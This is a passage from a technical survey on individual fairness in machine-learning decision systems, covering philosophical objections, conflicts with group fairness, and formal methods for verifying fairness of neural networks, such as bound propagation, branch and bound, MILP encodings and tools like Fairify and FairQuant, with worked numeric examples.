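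Communities may also disagree about who counts as similar. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, calculates how far scores must move to meet a new standard. Take five people with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a rule that similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. One standard counts the first and second person as similar, and the third and fourth. Another pairs the second with the third, and the fourth with the fifth. Either standard can be met without changing any score by more than 0.1. If the developer doesn't know which applies and must satisfy both, the rules link all five people in a chain, and at least one score must move by 0.4 or more. Asking the community first therefore avoids much larger changes to the scores. Shah also warns that rules covering only pairs within a community would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in another.

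Studies of affected people suggest that a single fairness formula will rarely satisfy them. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants assessed a credit model, and only six applied the same measure to every feature they had selected. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) cites earlier findings that experts rely on group measures, while affected people give more weight to individual fairness or a combination of the two, and prefer to define their own criteria.

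### Is it enough to treat like cases alike?

Individual fairness is a mathematical version of Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Binns reports the old objection that the maxim is empty because it does not say what makes two cases alike. Fleisher applies the objection to algorithms with two imaginary universities. One uses a model that has learned to prefer white applicants by copying the admissions committee's past decisions. This preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset unequal access to test preparation. Either model would be individually fair under a suitable measure of distance between applicants, so we cannot use the definition to distinguish them without first judging which use of race is fair.

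A defender can answer that the distance is still a useful way to collect such judgements and apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising, but doubts that a distance always exists. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If being undecided means that both are equally far from an ideal applicant, Claire must be as far away as Bridget before and after her score rises. But the higher score also brings Claire closer to the ideal, so no distance can fit all of the committee's judgements.

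This argument works against distances that combine all features into one number. It is weaker against rules like that of Ruoss and colleagues, which give each feature its own tolerance, so that more charity work cannot offset fewer science prizes. Such a rule would probably count Bridget and Claire as dissimilar and so would not require similar decisions for them.

The flip test assumes that it is always wrong for the sensitive attribute to affect a decision. Fleisher points out that this also rules out corrections such as the second university's extra points. The bank's corrected network, 1 − x + s, fails the test for the same reason.

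### The conflict with group fairness

Group fairness often means statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition on individuals guarantees approximate parity only when the two groups have similar distributions under the chosen distance. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the distance divides everyone into people with low and high credit scores. The low-score group contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority. A lender who offers worse terms to the low-score group treats similar people alike, but gives those terms to 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority.

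Imposing parity can leave the lender unable to distinguish between applicants at all. If the whole minority were in the low group, parity would require its chance of the better offer to equal the majority's average. Everyone in the low group must have the same chance, including any from the majority, so the high group would need that chance too. To avoid this, Dwork and colleagues suggest either changing the distance or keeping the individual condition within the minority and within the majority while relaxing it between them.

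Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. Someone who blames unjust structures for a disparity can choose parity or a distance adjusted for group membership. Someone who attributes it to personal choices can choose an unadjusted distance or equal calibration, a group measure that asks whether predictions are equally reliable for both groups. The bank example supports Binns, because correcting for the clerks' bias also equalises the approval rates. But once the distance is fixed, the arithmetic of Dwork and colleagues still applies, so Binns's argument leaves people to dispute which distance to choose.

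The two kinds of measure also produce different evidence. Ben-David and colleagues stress that two people are enough to show a violation of similarity-based individual fairness, so an applicant who was refused a loan can point to a similar applicant who got one. In the bank example, the gap between 70 and 40 approvals is visible only by counting the whole group.

### A network that refuses everyone

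If c(**x**) is the same for every record, every pair gets the same decision, so local and global robustness hold at any radius, and attribute-flip and relaxed fairness hold with any tolerances. If the score is also constant, the epsilon-delta form holds with δ = 0. Fleisher uses the example of a college that rejects all applicants to argue that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness. One reply is that the college is unjust or foolish but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a capable applicant who called the rejection unfair would seem to be right, and that accepting this reply would make individual fairness less relevant to ethical decisions.

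In a less extreme case, a system that scores people's risk of reoffending raises everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so any bound on those differences still holds.

A certificate therefore has to be read alongside the network's accuracy, and overall accuracy may not be enough. The model that always predicts the lower income is right about 75% of the time on the census data and has a perfect certificate, yet it is wrong about everyone who earned more than 50,000 dollars.

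## How is a property proved for one person's record?

The easiest property to prove is attribute-flip fairness for one person. If the sensitive attributes take only a few values, we can run the network once for each combination of values and compare the decisions. With two sexes and five races, this takes ten runs. If all ten decisions match, the property is proved, because it covers only these ten records.

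Consider again the example network with the score

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.2s) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.2s) − 0.6.

An applicant with education x₁ = 0.7 and weekly hours x₂ = 0.5 scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1 if s = 0, and 1.4 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 if s = 1. The network approves both times, so two runs prove attribute-flip fairness for this applicant.

The flip test in *Correct-By-Construction* does the same for every record in a test set. If the test tries every value of the sensitive attribute, a pass proves the property for that person's record. When the network was trained in the ordinary way, only 25.6% of the records in a dataset of law students passed.

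Enumeration also works for small tolerances on whole-number features, but the number of runs grows quickly. Suppose age and weekly hours may each differ by up to five, and capital gains by up to 5,000 dollars. That allows 11 values each for age and hours, and as many as 10,001 for capital gains. With ten combinations of sex and race, this makes about 12 million records. If capital losses may also differ by up to 200 dollars, there are almost 5 billion. A fast computer could still run them all for one person. But enumeration is impossible if a feature can take any real value in a range, as Ruoss and colleagues point out.

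### Interval bound propagation

Bound propagation gets around this by sending a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from the limits in the previous layer. Suppose a neuron has weights wᵢ and bias b, and its inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Ma and colleagues give the limits on its sum as

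- lower limit = b + Σ (max(0, wᵢ)·lᵢ + min(0, wᵢ)·uᵢ)
- upper limit = b + Σ (max(0, wᵢ)·uᵢ + min(0, wᵢ)·lᵢ)

To find the lowest possible sum, we take the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. To find the highest possible sum, we do the reverse. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to these two sums gives its lowest and highest possible outputs. The calculation takes about as much arithmetic as two ordinary runs of the network.

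Now let s be any number from 0 to 1 for the applicant at (0.7, 0.5). The first hidden neuron, h₁, computes 1.2 + 0.2s, so it lies between 1.2 and 1.4. The second, h₂, computes 0.5 + 0.2s and lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The limits on the score are

- lower limit = 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.1
- upper limit = 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.3

The interval from −0.1 to 0.3 includes scores that mean approval and scores that mean refusal, so the result is undecided, although the actual score is 0.1 for every s.

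The lower limit combines h₁ = 1.2, which requires s = 0, with h₂ = 0.7, which requires s = 1, and no applicant can have both. Interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, so it ignores that both neurons depend on the same s. If we keep the expressions instead, the score is (1.2 + 0.2s) − (0.5 + 0.2s) − 0.6. The terms in s cancel, so the score is exactly 0.1 for every allowed s, which proves the property for this record.

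Some verifiers preserve this link with shapes called zonotopes, which describe each neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns. If e is an unknown between −1 and 1, then s = 0.5 + 0.5e, and the two neurons are 1.3 + 0.1e and 0.6 + 0.1e. Subtracting one from the other removes e, and the score is again 0.1.

Another remedy is to cut the range of s into pieces and use plain intervals on each. With four equal pieces, every piece gives a score between 0.05 and 0.15, so the network approves across the whole range. This works well when few inputs vary, but if 20 inputs vary and we cut each range into four, we get about a trillion pieces.

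### Linear relaxation of an unstable ReLU

The terms in s cancelled because both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged. A ReLU is stable if its input z cannot change sign within the permitted range. If z is never negative, the output is always z, and if z is never positive, the output is always 0. An unstable ReLU outputs z for some values in the range and 0 for others, so no single linear expression describes it.

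Linear relaxation encloses the output h of an unstable ReLU between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together, the three lines form a triangle that contains the graph.

We can try this on the other small network described earlier, from Ma and colleagues. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), and its score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. Suppose the sensitive attribute x₁ can be anything from 0 to 3, and the ordinary feature x₂ can vary by up to 1 from a person's value of 0. The true lowest score in this region is 0.1, so the network approves everyone in it.

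Interval propagation gives both ReLU inputs the range from −6 to 9, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 9. The lower limit on the score is therefore 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. With linear relaxation, the upper lines are

- h₁ ≤ 0.6(x₁ + 6x₂ + 6)
- h₂ ≤ 0.6(x₁ − 6x₂ + 6)

When we add them, x₂ cancels and the total is at most 0.6(2x₁ + 12), which is 10.8 at x₁ = 3. The lower limit on the score rises to −0.08, which is much closer to the true minimum but still below the threshold.

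CROWN and DeepPoly are widely used methods of this kind. They carry linear expressions through the network, which keeps track of how neurons that share an input depend on each other. For speed, they use one lower line per neuron instead of two. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. α-CROWN, a refinement, adjusts each α automatically to tighten the final limits.

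Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, need different bounding lines. Benussi and colleagues divide the range of a neuron's input into pieces on which the curve bends only one way. On each piece, the curve lies between the straight line joining its end points and the tangent at its midpoint. These two lines limit the neuron's output, and using more pieces makes the limits tighter.

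### Branch and bound

When the limits are inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases. It picks an unstable neuron and treats the inputs that switch it on (z ≥ 0) separately from those that switch it off (z < 0). The neuron is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to relax it. The verifier then recomputes the limits, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. This method is called branch and bound, and most modern verifiers use it, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026).

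Two splits complete the proof for the network of Ma and colleagues:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Lower limit on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Not split | 0.1 | Proved |
| On | Not split | −0.08 | Split again |
| On | Off | 0.1 | Proved |
| On | On | 0.4 | Proved |

In the first row, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 9, so the score is at least 0.1 and the second neuron needs no split. In the last row, the two neurons add up to 2x₁, which is at most 6. The three proved cases cover the whole region, so the network approves every input in it.

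If the verifier finds an input that breaks the property in any of the cases, it can stop and report a counterexample. The property holds if every case is proved and the limits are sound. With enough time, splitting always reaches a verdict for a ReLU network, because the network has a finite number of neurons and is linear once each neuron is fixed as on or off.

Some combinations of cases are impossible. In the example, no input switches both neurons off, because their inputs add up to 2x₁, which is never negative. Elsaleh and colleagues call such a combination a conflict and have the verifier store it. A conflict found for one set of inputs also holds for any subset, since removing inputs cannot make an impossible combination possible. This helps when searching for a person's robustness radius, because the verifier has to check one radius after another. In their experiments on this and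 two other tasks, storing conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

Verifiers can also split the inputs, as in the example with four ranges of s. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems but splits neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### Exact encodings and the worst case

A third approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some variables must be whole numbers, and all constraints are linear. Ruoss and colleagues use an encoding by Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake, which adds a variable a to each unstable neuron. This variable is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. In the usual form, the constraints are

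h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. When a = 0, the first and third force h to be zero. The encoding therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly. To prove an approval, the solver looks for the lowest score among all permitted inputs and checks that it is not below zero.

If a could be any number between 0 and 1, the four constraints would describe the same triangle as linear relaxation. MILP solvers typically start from such a relaxation and then branch on the whole-number variables. They also need the limits l and u, which usually come from bound propagation. Tighter limits help by shrinking the triangles and showing that more neurons are stable.

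The other main kind of exact method uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. An SMT solver searches for on-or-off choices and input values that together break the property. If it shows that none exist, the property holds.

Exact methods can take very long in the worst case. Twenty unstable neurons have about a million combinations of on and off, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. Bounds usually rule out most of these combinations, but no known method is fast on every network. Elsaleh and colleagues note that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result from the work that introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but finding one, or ruling one out, is as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

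The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and one condition of the puzzle is "a or b or not c". A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is zero only if the inputs meet every condition. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly.

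### One-hot categories, whole numbers and impossible people

These methods treat the permitted inputs as a continuous region, but most points in a region around a census record don't describe a possible person. Race, for example, is one-hot encoded as five inputs, with 1 for the person's race and 0 for the others. Ruoss and colleagues explain why a tolerance on each input does not express a change of race. A tolerance of 0.3 allows values such as 0.7 and 0.3 but never a complete change, while a tolerance of 0.9 allows all five inputs to be 0.9 at the same time.

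A verifier can let all five race inputs range from 0 to 1. This region contains every real category, so a proof over it is valid, but the extra points make the proof harder to find. Suppose a neuron multiplies each input by 0.2 and adds the results. The total is 0.2 for every real person, but interval propagation gives a range from 0 to 1. If the verifier also requires the five inputs to add up to 1, the total is again exactly 0.2. In general, a one-hot group then contributes an amount between its smallest and largest weight, and real categories reach both extremes.

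An exact encoding can restrict the category variables to whole numbers. Ruoss and colleagues give each category a variable that is 0 or 1 and require each group to add up to 1. They fix the variables of any feature that must not change, and allow numerical features to vary within their tolerances. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) makes a similar correction for decision trees, so that each group of inputs stands for exactly one category. If there are few categories, it is simpler to enumerate the combinations, such as the ten combinations of sex and race, and use bounds for the numerical features within each.

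Encodings of numbers can also allow bit patterns that don't represent any number. The networks in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* take numbers in a thermometer encoding, where the number of leading ones gives the level. With five bits, level 3 is 11100 and level 4 is 11110, but 10100 is invalid. The verifier therefore requires every input to be a valid encoding.

If a feature takes only whole numbers, a proof over a continuous range holds for every whole number in it, but a counterexample may fall between them. For example, education in the census data has only 16 levels, so a verifier that allows any number in the range may report a counterexample with a value between two levels, which no applicant can have.

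Some records combine valid values that are inconsistent with each other. The census data lists "husband" and "wife" as household relationships, so changing only the sex of a husband produces a female husband. If a network uses education both as a category and as a number, changing only the number produces a record with two different education levels.

Developers can exclude such records with additional constraints, many of which can be expressed in the logical rules of Ruoss and colleagues. But exclusions weaken the property. If the rules forbid female husbands, a man recorded as a husband has no female counterpart, so the network passes the flip test for him regardless of how sex affects its output. Comparing him with a wife avoids this, but it changes two features and requires a judgement about which other features should change with sex. It is safer to try the larger set, without exclusions,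 first, because a proof that covers impossible people also covers the real ones. If there is a counterexample, developers can then check whether it describes someone who could exist.

### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool in the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses a MILP solver for some smaller networks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its two developers created it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

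None of the 30 benchmarks uses census data. The networks in one benchmark, safeNLP, have 30 inputs and a hidden layer of 128 neurons, which makes them close in size to the census networks. They classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then has to show that the network assigns the right class to every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence, much as most points near a census record don't correspond to any person.

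The two best tools settled all 1,080 safeNLP problems within the 20-second limit per problem, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does no branching, searches for counterexamples by following the slope of the network's output, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs, so bound propagation alone failed to prove more than half of the true properties.

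These results suggest that a proof for one census record should usually take seconds or less. Ruoss and colleagues report an average of 0.29 seconds per person on the census data, for models with a hidden layer of 20 neurons. Some of their rules let numerical features vary by 0.3 standard deviations, or about four years for age. Biswas and Rajan had difficulty with networks of similar size when they ran the solver without simplification, but it had to consider every pair of applicants in the domain.

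A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The best tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties allowed only a single pixel to change. On a benchmark of much smaller image classifiers, it settled only 38 of 60 problems, but the organisers had chosen some of these because the same tool had already failed on them. The number of unstable neurons often matters more than size. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

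The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on safeNLP, while the winner gave one. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the result of each calculation. If a counterexample misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the organisers attribute this to rounding. They give the tool its points but do not penalise another tool for having proved the property. An applicant whose score is this close to the cut-off could therefore have a proof of approval and still be refused by the running network. PyRAT can account for rounding in its limits, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

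## How is fairness checked for every possible applicant?

Checking global fairness means comparing two runs of the network, while a verifier built for local robustness considers only one. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) explain in *FairQuant* that such a verifier, if given the whole domain as its set of inputs, tries to prove that everybody gets the same decision, which is false for any useful network.

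### Joining two copies

In 2022, Khedr and Shoukry solved this problem with a construction from program verification. They place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network, the product network. If a layer of the original has weights **W** and biases **b**, the same layer of the product network has

- weights: **W** and **W** on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere
- biases: **b** followed by **b**

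The zeros keep the copies separate, so the product network takes a pair (**x**, **x**′) and returns both scores. Relaxed fairness then becomes an ordinary question about inputs and outputs. The precondition says that the two records are similar, with |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, and the verifier looks for a pair with

f(**x**) ≥ 0 and f(**x**′) < 0.

Both records range over the same domain, so a verifier that searches for an approval in the first copy of the network and a refusal in the second also covers the reverse case.

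In the altered example network from earlier, whose score is x₁ + 0.2s − 0.6, two applicants with education of 0.45 form such a pair if one has s = 1 and the other has s = 0.

Khedr and Shoukry's tool, CertiFair, gives the product network to an existing verifier, PeregriNN, which relaxes the ReLUs and refines the relaxation until it can determine whether the property holds. PeregriNN is sound and complete for ReLU networks, so CertiFair is too. But the product network has twice as many neurons as the original, which squares the number of on-or-off combinations. With 20 unstable neurons in the original, the number rises from about a million to about a trillion. The networks in the main experiments had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each.

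### Following the difference between the runs

Bound propagation works poorly on a product network if it treats the copies as unrelated. The original example network has the score

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.2s) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.2s) − 0.6,

and it has attribute-flip fairness because the terms in s cancel. With education and hours anywhere from 0 to 1, interval propagation gives a score between −1.6 and 1.4 for s = 0 and the same range for s = 1. These ranges allow an approval in one copy and a refusal in the other, so the result is undecided.

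We can prove the property by tracking the difference between the copies. Changing s from 0 to 1 raises the input of each hidden neuron by 0.2. Both neurons are active for every input in the domain, so their outputs also rise by 0.2. The output neuron subtracts one from the other, so the increases cancel and the score stays the same for every applicant.

Fukuda and colleagues use this idea in SABRE, a verifier published in August 2026 that builds on an earlier tool called RaVeN. For each neuron, it bounds the difference Δ between the neuron's inputs in the two runs. The biases cancel, so only the weights matter. After a ReLU, the difference between the outputs always lies between 0 and Δ. If Δ can be anything from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, two straight lines enclose the output difference:

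- lower line: l(u − Δ)/(u − l)
- upper line: u(Δ − l)/(u − l)

These lines are loose near Δ = 0. When Δ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, they allow an output difference of up to 0.05 in either direction at Δ = 0, where the true difference is zero. SABRE therefore splits the problem into one case where Δ is negative and one where it is positive, which removes this slack. Earlier branch-and-bound methods split on whether a single neuron in one of the runs is on or off.

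The method is still incomplete after splitting on the sign of Δ. If Δ is 0.1, the output difference is 0.1 when the neuron is on in both runs, 0 when it is off in both, and between 0 and 0.1 when it is on in only one. SABRE still has to allow for all three cases. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems about bounds on score differences, using networks for aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition. It solved more of them, in less time, than methods that split individual neurons. They did not test it on fairness, though changing a sensitive attribute also produces a pair of runs whose difference SABRE could track.

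### Splitting the domain and pruning the network

Fairify (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) also compares two copies of the network, but it first makes them smaller. It can do this because many neurons stay off when the inputs cover only a small part of the domain, and a neuron that is always off can't affect the decision.

Fairify first divides the range of each feature into intervals no larger than a chosen size. Each part of the domain combines one interval from every feature. With a maximum size of 10, the census domain has 16,000 parts. One part contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, with similar limits on the other features. Fairify does not divide a feature that has a tolerance, because otherwise two similar people could fall into different parts and no query would compare them.

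For each part of the domain, Fairify computes interval limits on every neuron. If the upper limit on a neuron's sum is zero or less, it removes the neuron. If the lower limit is zero or more, it keeps the neuron but drops the ReLU, which has no effect there. For the remaining neurons, it uses a solver to check, one neuron at a time, whether the sum can be positive given the limits on the previous layer. This pruning is sound because the smaller network computes exactly the same scores as the original on that part of the domain.

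In the small example network from Ma and colleagues, the hidden neurons are ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), and the sensitive attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8. Suppose one part of the domain has x₂ between 2 and 3. The second neuron's sum is then at most 8 − 12 = −4, so its output is always 0 and Fairify removes it. The first neuron's sum is at least 12, so its ReLU has no effect and can be removed too. The score is then the linear function 1 − 0.1(x₁ + 6x₂), which is never above −0.2. The network therefore refuses everyone in this part, so no pair there gets different decisions.

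Finally, Fairify gives two copies of the pruned network to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, with a limit of 100 seconds per part in the main experiment. A counterexample in any part refutes fairness for the whole domain, so Z3 has to prove fairness on every part to certify the network. In the part with people in their eighties, pruning removed 86% of one census network's neurons, and Z3 found a violating pair in 21 seconds.

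Biswas and Rajan report that splitting the domain without pruning did no better than running the solver on the original network. With both splitting and pruning, Fairify reached a verdict on 19 of their 25 networks within 30 minutes each. The average share of neurons it pruned ranged from 11% in one network to 96% in another. Splitting the domain into smaller parts can allow more pruning. For one network that was undecided at first, reducing the maximum size of the parts from 10 to 6 raised the average share pruned from 67% to 92%, and Fairify then reached a verdict with twice the time limit.

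Using smaller parts also means there are more of them to check, which matters mainly for proofs. The quickest census network took 2.44 seconds per part on average, so checking all 16,000 parts one after another would take almost 11 hours. Fairify got through fewer than 5% of them in its 30 minutes. This is enough to refute fairness if a counterexample turns up early, but not to prove it. The parts are independent, however, so several computers could share the work.

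If the solver runs out of time on a part, Fairify prunes further by a rule of thumb: it runs the network on 1,000 random records and removes neurons that were never active and whose values differ clearly from those of the active neurons. Some of the removed neurons might still become active for a real applicant, so a proof then holds only for the pruned network, and a lender who kept the original would have no proof for that part. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network, and saw no loss of accuracy. But each part has its own pruned network, so a lender would have to send each applicant to the right one.

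### Measuring how much of the domain is fair

A single counterexample shows that a network is not globally fair, but it does not show how many records are affected. FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, estimates the share. It covers attribute-flip fairness, and its basic form handles a sensitive attribute with two values.

For a given part of the domain, FairQuant bounds the scores of each group separately. It uses symbolic intervals, which limit each neuron by linear expressions in the input features instead of fixed numbers. The two resulting ranges lead to one of three verdicts:

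| Scores of the first group | Scores of the second group | Verdict on the part |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | All positive | Fair |
| All negative | All negative | Fair |
| All positive | All negative, or the reverse | Unfair |
| Any other combination | | Undecided |

"Unfair" here means that every pair in the part gets different decisions, which is much stronger than finding one such pair. If the verdict is undecided, FairQuant cuts the part in two and checks each half. It splits along the feature with the greatest estimated influence, calculated as the score's steepest slope in that feature times the width of the feature's range.

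Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex x₂ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. There are 30 pairs of a woman and an otherwise identical man. The network computes

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)
- score = 0.2h₁ − h₂

Over the whole domain, the limits are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to about 2.37 for men, so the result is undecided. FairQuant then splits the range of interview scores, because the interview score has an estimated influence of 2.4, compared with 1.2 for experience. For scores of 4 and 5, the lower limits are 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men, so every applicant with these scores gets an offer, and 12 of the 30 pairs (40%) are fair. A further split proves the same for a score of 3, which brings the total to 18 pairs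 (60%).

The remaining 12 pairs have interview scores of 1 or 2. Direct calculation shows that the two applicants get the same decision in six of these pairs and different decisions in the other six, if a score of exactly zero counts as a refusal. For example, a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience scores 0.12 and gets an offer, while a man with the same interview score and experience scores −0.48 and does not. The true shares across all pairs are therefore 80% fair and 20% unfair.

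On larger domains, FairQuant stops before it has classified every input as fair or unfair. After 15 splits, it tests ten random records in each undecided part, and if it finds a violation, it leaves that part undecided. After 20 splits, when a part covers about a millionth of the domain, it stops splitting even if it has found no violation. The shares of inputs it reports as fair and unfair are therefore lower bounds.

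FairQuant can also leave a part undecided even when there is no discrimination, because it calls a part fair only if it can show that everyone in that part gets the same decision. In the original example network, the decision changes at education of 0.6 for both values of s. Any part that includes people on both sides of 0.6 stays undecided, however small it is, even though the sensitive attribute never affects the score. Fairify's solver can prove such a part fair because it compares only pairs of people with the same education.

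The shares are also fractions of all possible applicants, not of real ones. FairQuant counts every combination of feature values equally, so a 90-year-old with enormous capital gains counts as much as a typical applicant. Kim and colleagues note that users could supply a more realistic distribution.

FairQuant's main advantage is speed. Kim and colleagues report that Libra, a fairness verifier from 2020, needed several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons. Ma and colleagues describe the solver-based DeepGemini as limited in scale. FairQuant took between one second and eight minutes on each census network. It finished checking a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in 101 seconds and left nothing undecided. It probably helped that this network had only six input features, because FairQuant splits inputs rather than neurons.

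Counting the parts of the input domain that contain a counterexample can overstate how unfair a network is. When Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on a network trained on German Credit, it found counterexamples in 194 of 201 parts and found six parts to be fair. A single pair of records was enough to classify each of the 194 parts as unfair, in a domain with more than 435 trillion records. FairQuant proved that at least 58% of the same domain was fair.

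### Bounding the largest gap in scores

Benussi and colleagues check the epsilon-delta form of fairness, which limits differences in scores. Their 2022 method looks for the largest gap between similar people and compares it with the permitted gap:

δₘₐₓ = max |f(**x**) − f(**x**′)| over all pairs with d(**x**, **x**′) ≤ ε,

where f is the probability after the sigmoid.

This search is written as a mixed-integer linear program with one set of variables for each of the two records. It uses linear bounds on smooth activation functions, including the final sigmoid.

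The distance d can come from data. One option is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(**x**, **x**′) = √((**x** − **x**′)ᵀ **S** (**x** − **x**′)),

where the matrix **S** sets how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. If occupation correlates strongly with sex, for example, a learned **S** can treat people in different occupations as closer together than an ordinary distance would.

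A linear program can't contain the square root or the squares, so Benussi and colleagues replace the set of similar pairs with a box that surrounds it. Suppose there are two features, the distance is √(a² + 0.25b²) for differences a and b, and ε is 0.1. The box allows a up to 0.1 and b up to 0.2. When both are at their maximum, the true distance is about 0.14, so the box includes some pairs that don't count as similar. The result is still sound because the box contains every similar pair, but the reported gap can be larger than the true one. When **S** links features to each other, the method first rotates the axes so the same calculation works.

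The solver can prove fairness before it finishes. At every step it has a lower and an upper limit on the program's maximum gap. An upper limit of 0.04 proves the property if the permitted gap is 0.05, so the solver can stop. If the permitted gap is 0.03, it has to continue. A lower limit above the permitted gap doesn't by itself disprove fairness, because it may come from a pair of records that only the approximations allow. Running the network on both records shows whether the gap is real.

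Benussi and colleagues gave the solver up to 180 seconds for networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and also reported tests on networks with thousands of neurons. In the worst case, the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Leaving out uncertain decisions

Athavale and colleagues require agreement only if the network is sufficiently confident about at least one of two similar people, which allows decisions to change near a cut-off. To check this property, they join two copies of the network and use Marabou, an existing verifier, to search for a similar pair with

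- different decisions, and
- a confidence above the threshold κ for the first person.

Confidence is difficult to check because Marabou accepts only piecewise-linear functions. Networks with several output neurons turn their scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials and so is not piecewise linear. Athavale and colleagues therefore express softmax through a sigmoid and a maximum, and replace the sigmoid with 35 straight segments.

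With two classes, softmax is exactly a sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so the only error comes from the segments. With n classes, the error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2e,

where e is the error of the segmented sigmoid. The first term is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three, and 0.33 for five. To certify a three-class network at a threshold of 0.9, the verifier has to prove the property at about 0.73. This extra margin keeps proofs sound, but a counterexample may have a true confidence below the threshold. It also explains why Athavale and colleagues limit the method to between two and five classes.

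The tool can also search for the lowest confidence threshold at which the property holds. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.75 if that fails, and keeps halving the remaining range. For a German Credit network, the search took 45 seconds and showed that global robustness holds above a confidence of 0.75.

That result may not protect any applicant. The proof held for every tolerance Athavale and colleagues tried, up to 1. A tolerance of 1 lets every category change, and if the numerical features run from 0 to 1, it makes any two records similar. The property can then hold only if the network gives everyone the same decision or its confidence never exceeds the threshold. This network gave different decisions at lower thresholds, so if the features are scaled this way, no applicant could have a confidence above 0.75. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can satisfy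 the property without protecting anyone, but argue that such a network is undesirable anyway.

For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the tool could prove fairness only above a confidence of 0.999. The proof took almost three hours. At a lower threshold, the tool had found a counterexample in 18 seconds. A proof at 0.999 covers only pairs of people in which the network is almost certain about at least one person. All the networks in these experiments had at most 50 neurons.

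### Covering the people who are likely to apply

A global proof also has to cover people who will never apply. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. The paper instead starts from a sample of real people and examines how unfair the network could be on average if future applicants differed from that sample by a limited amount.

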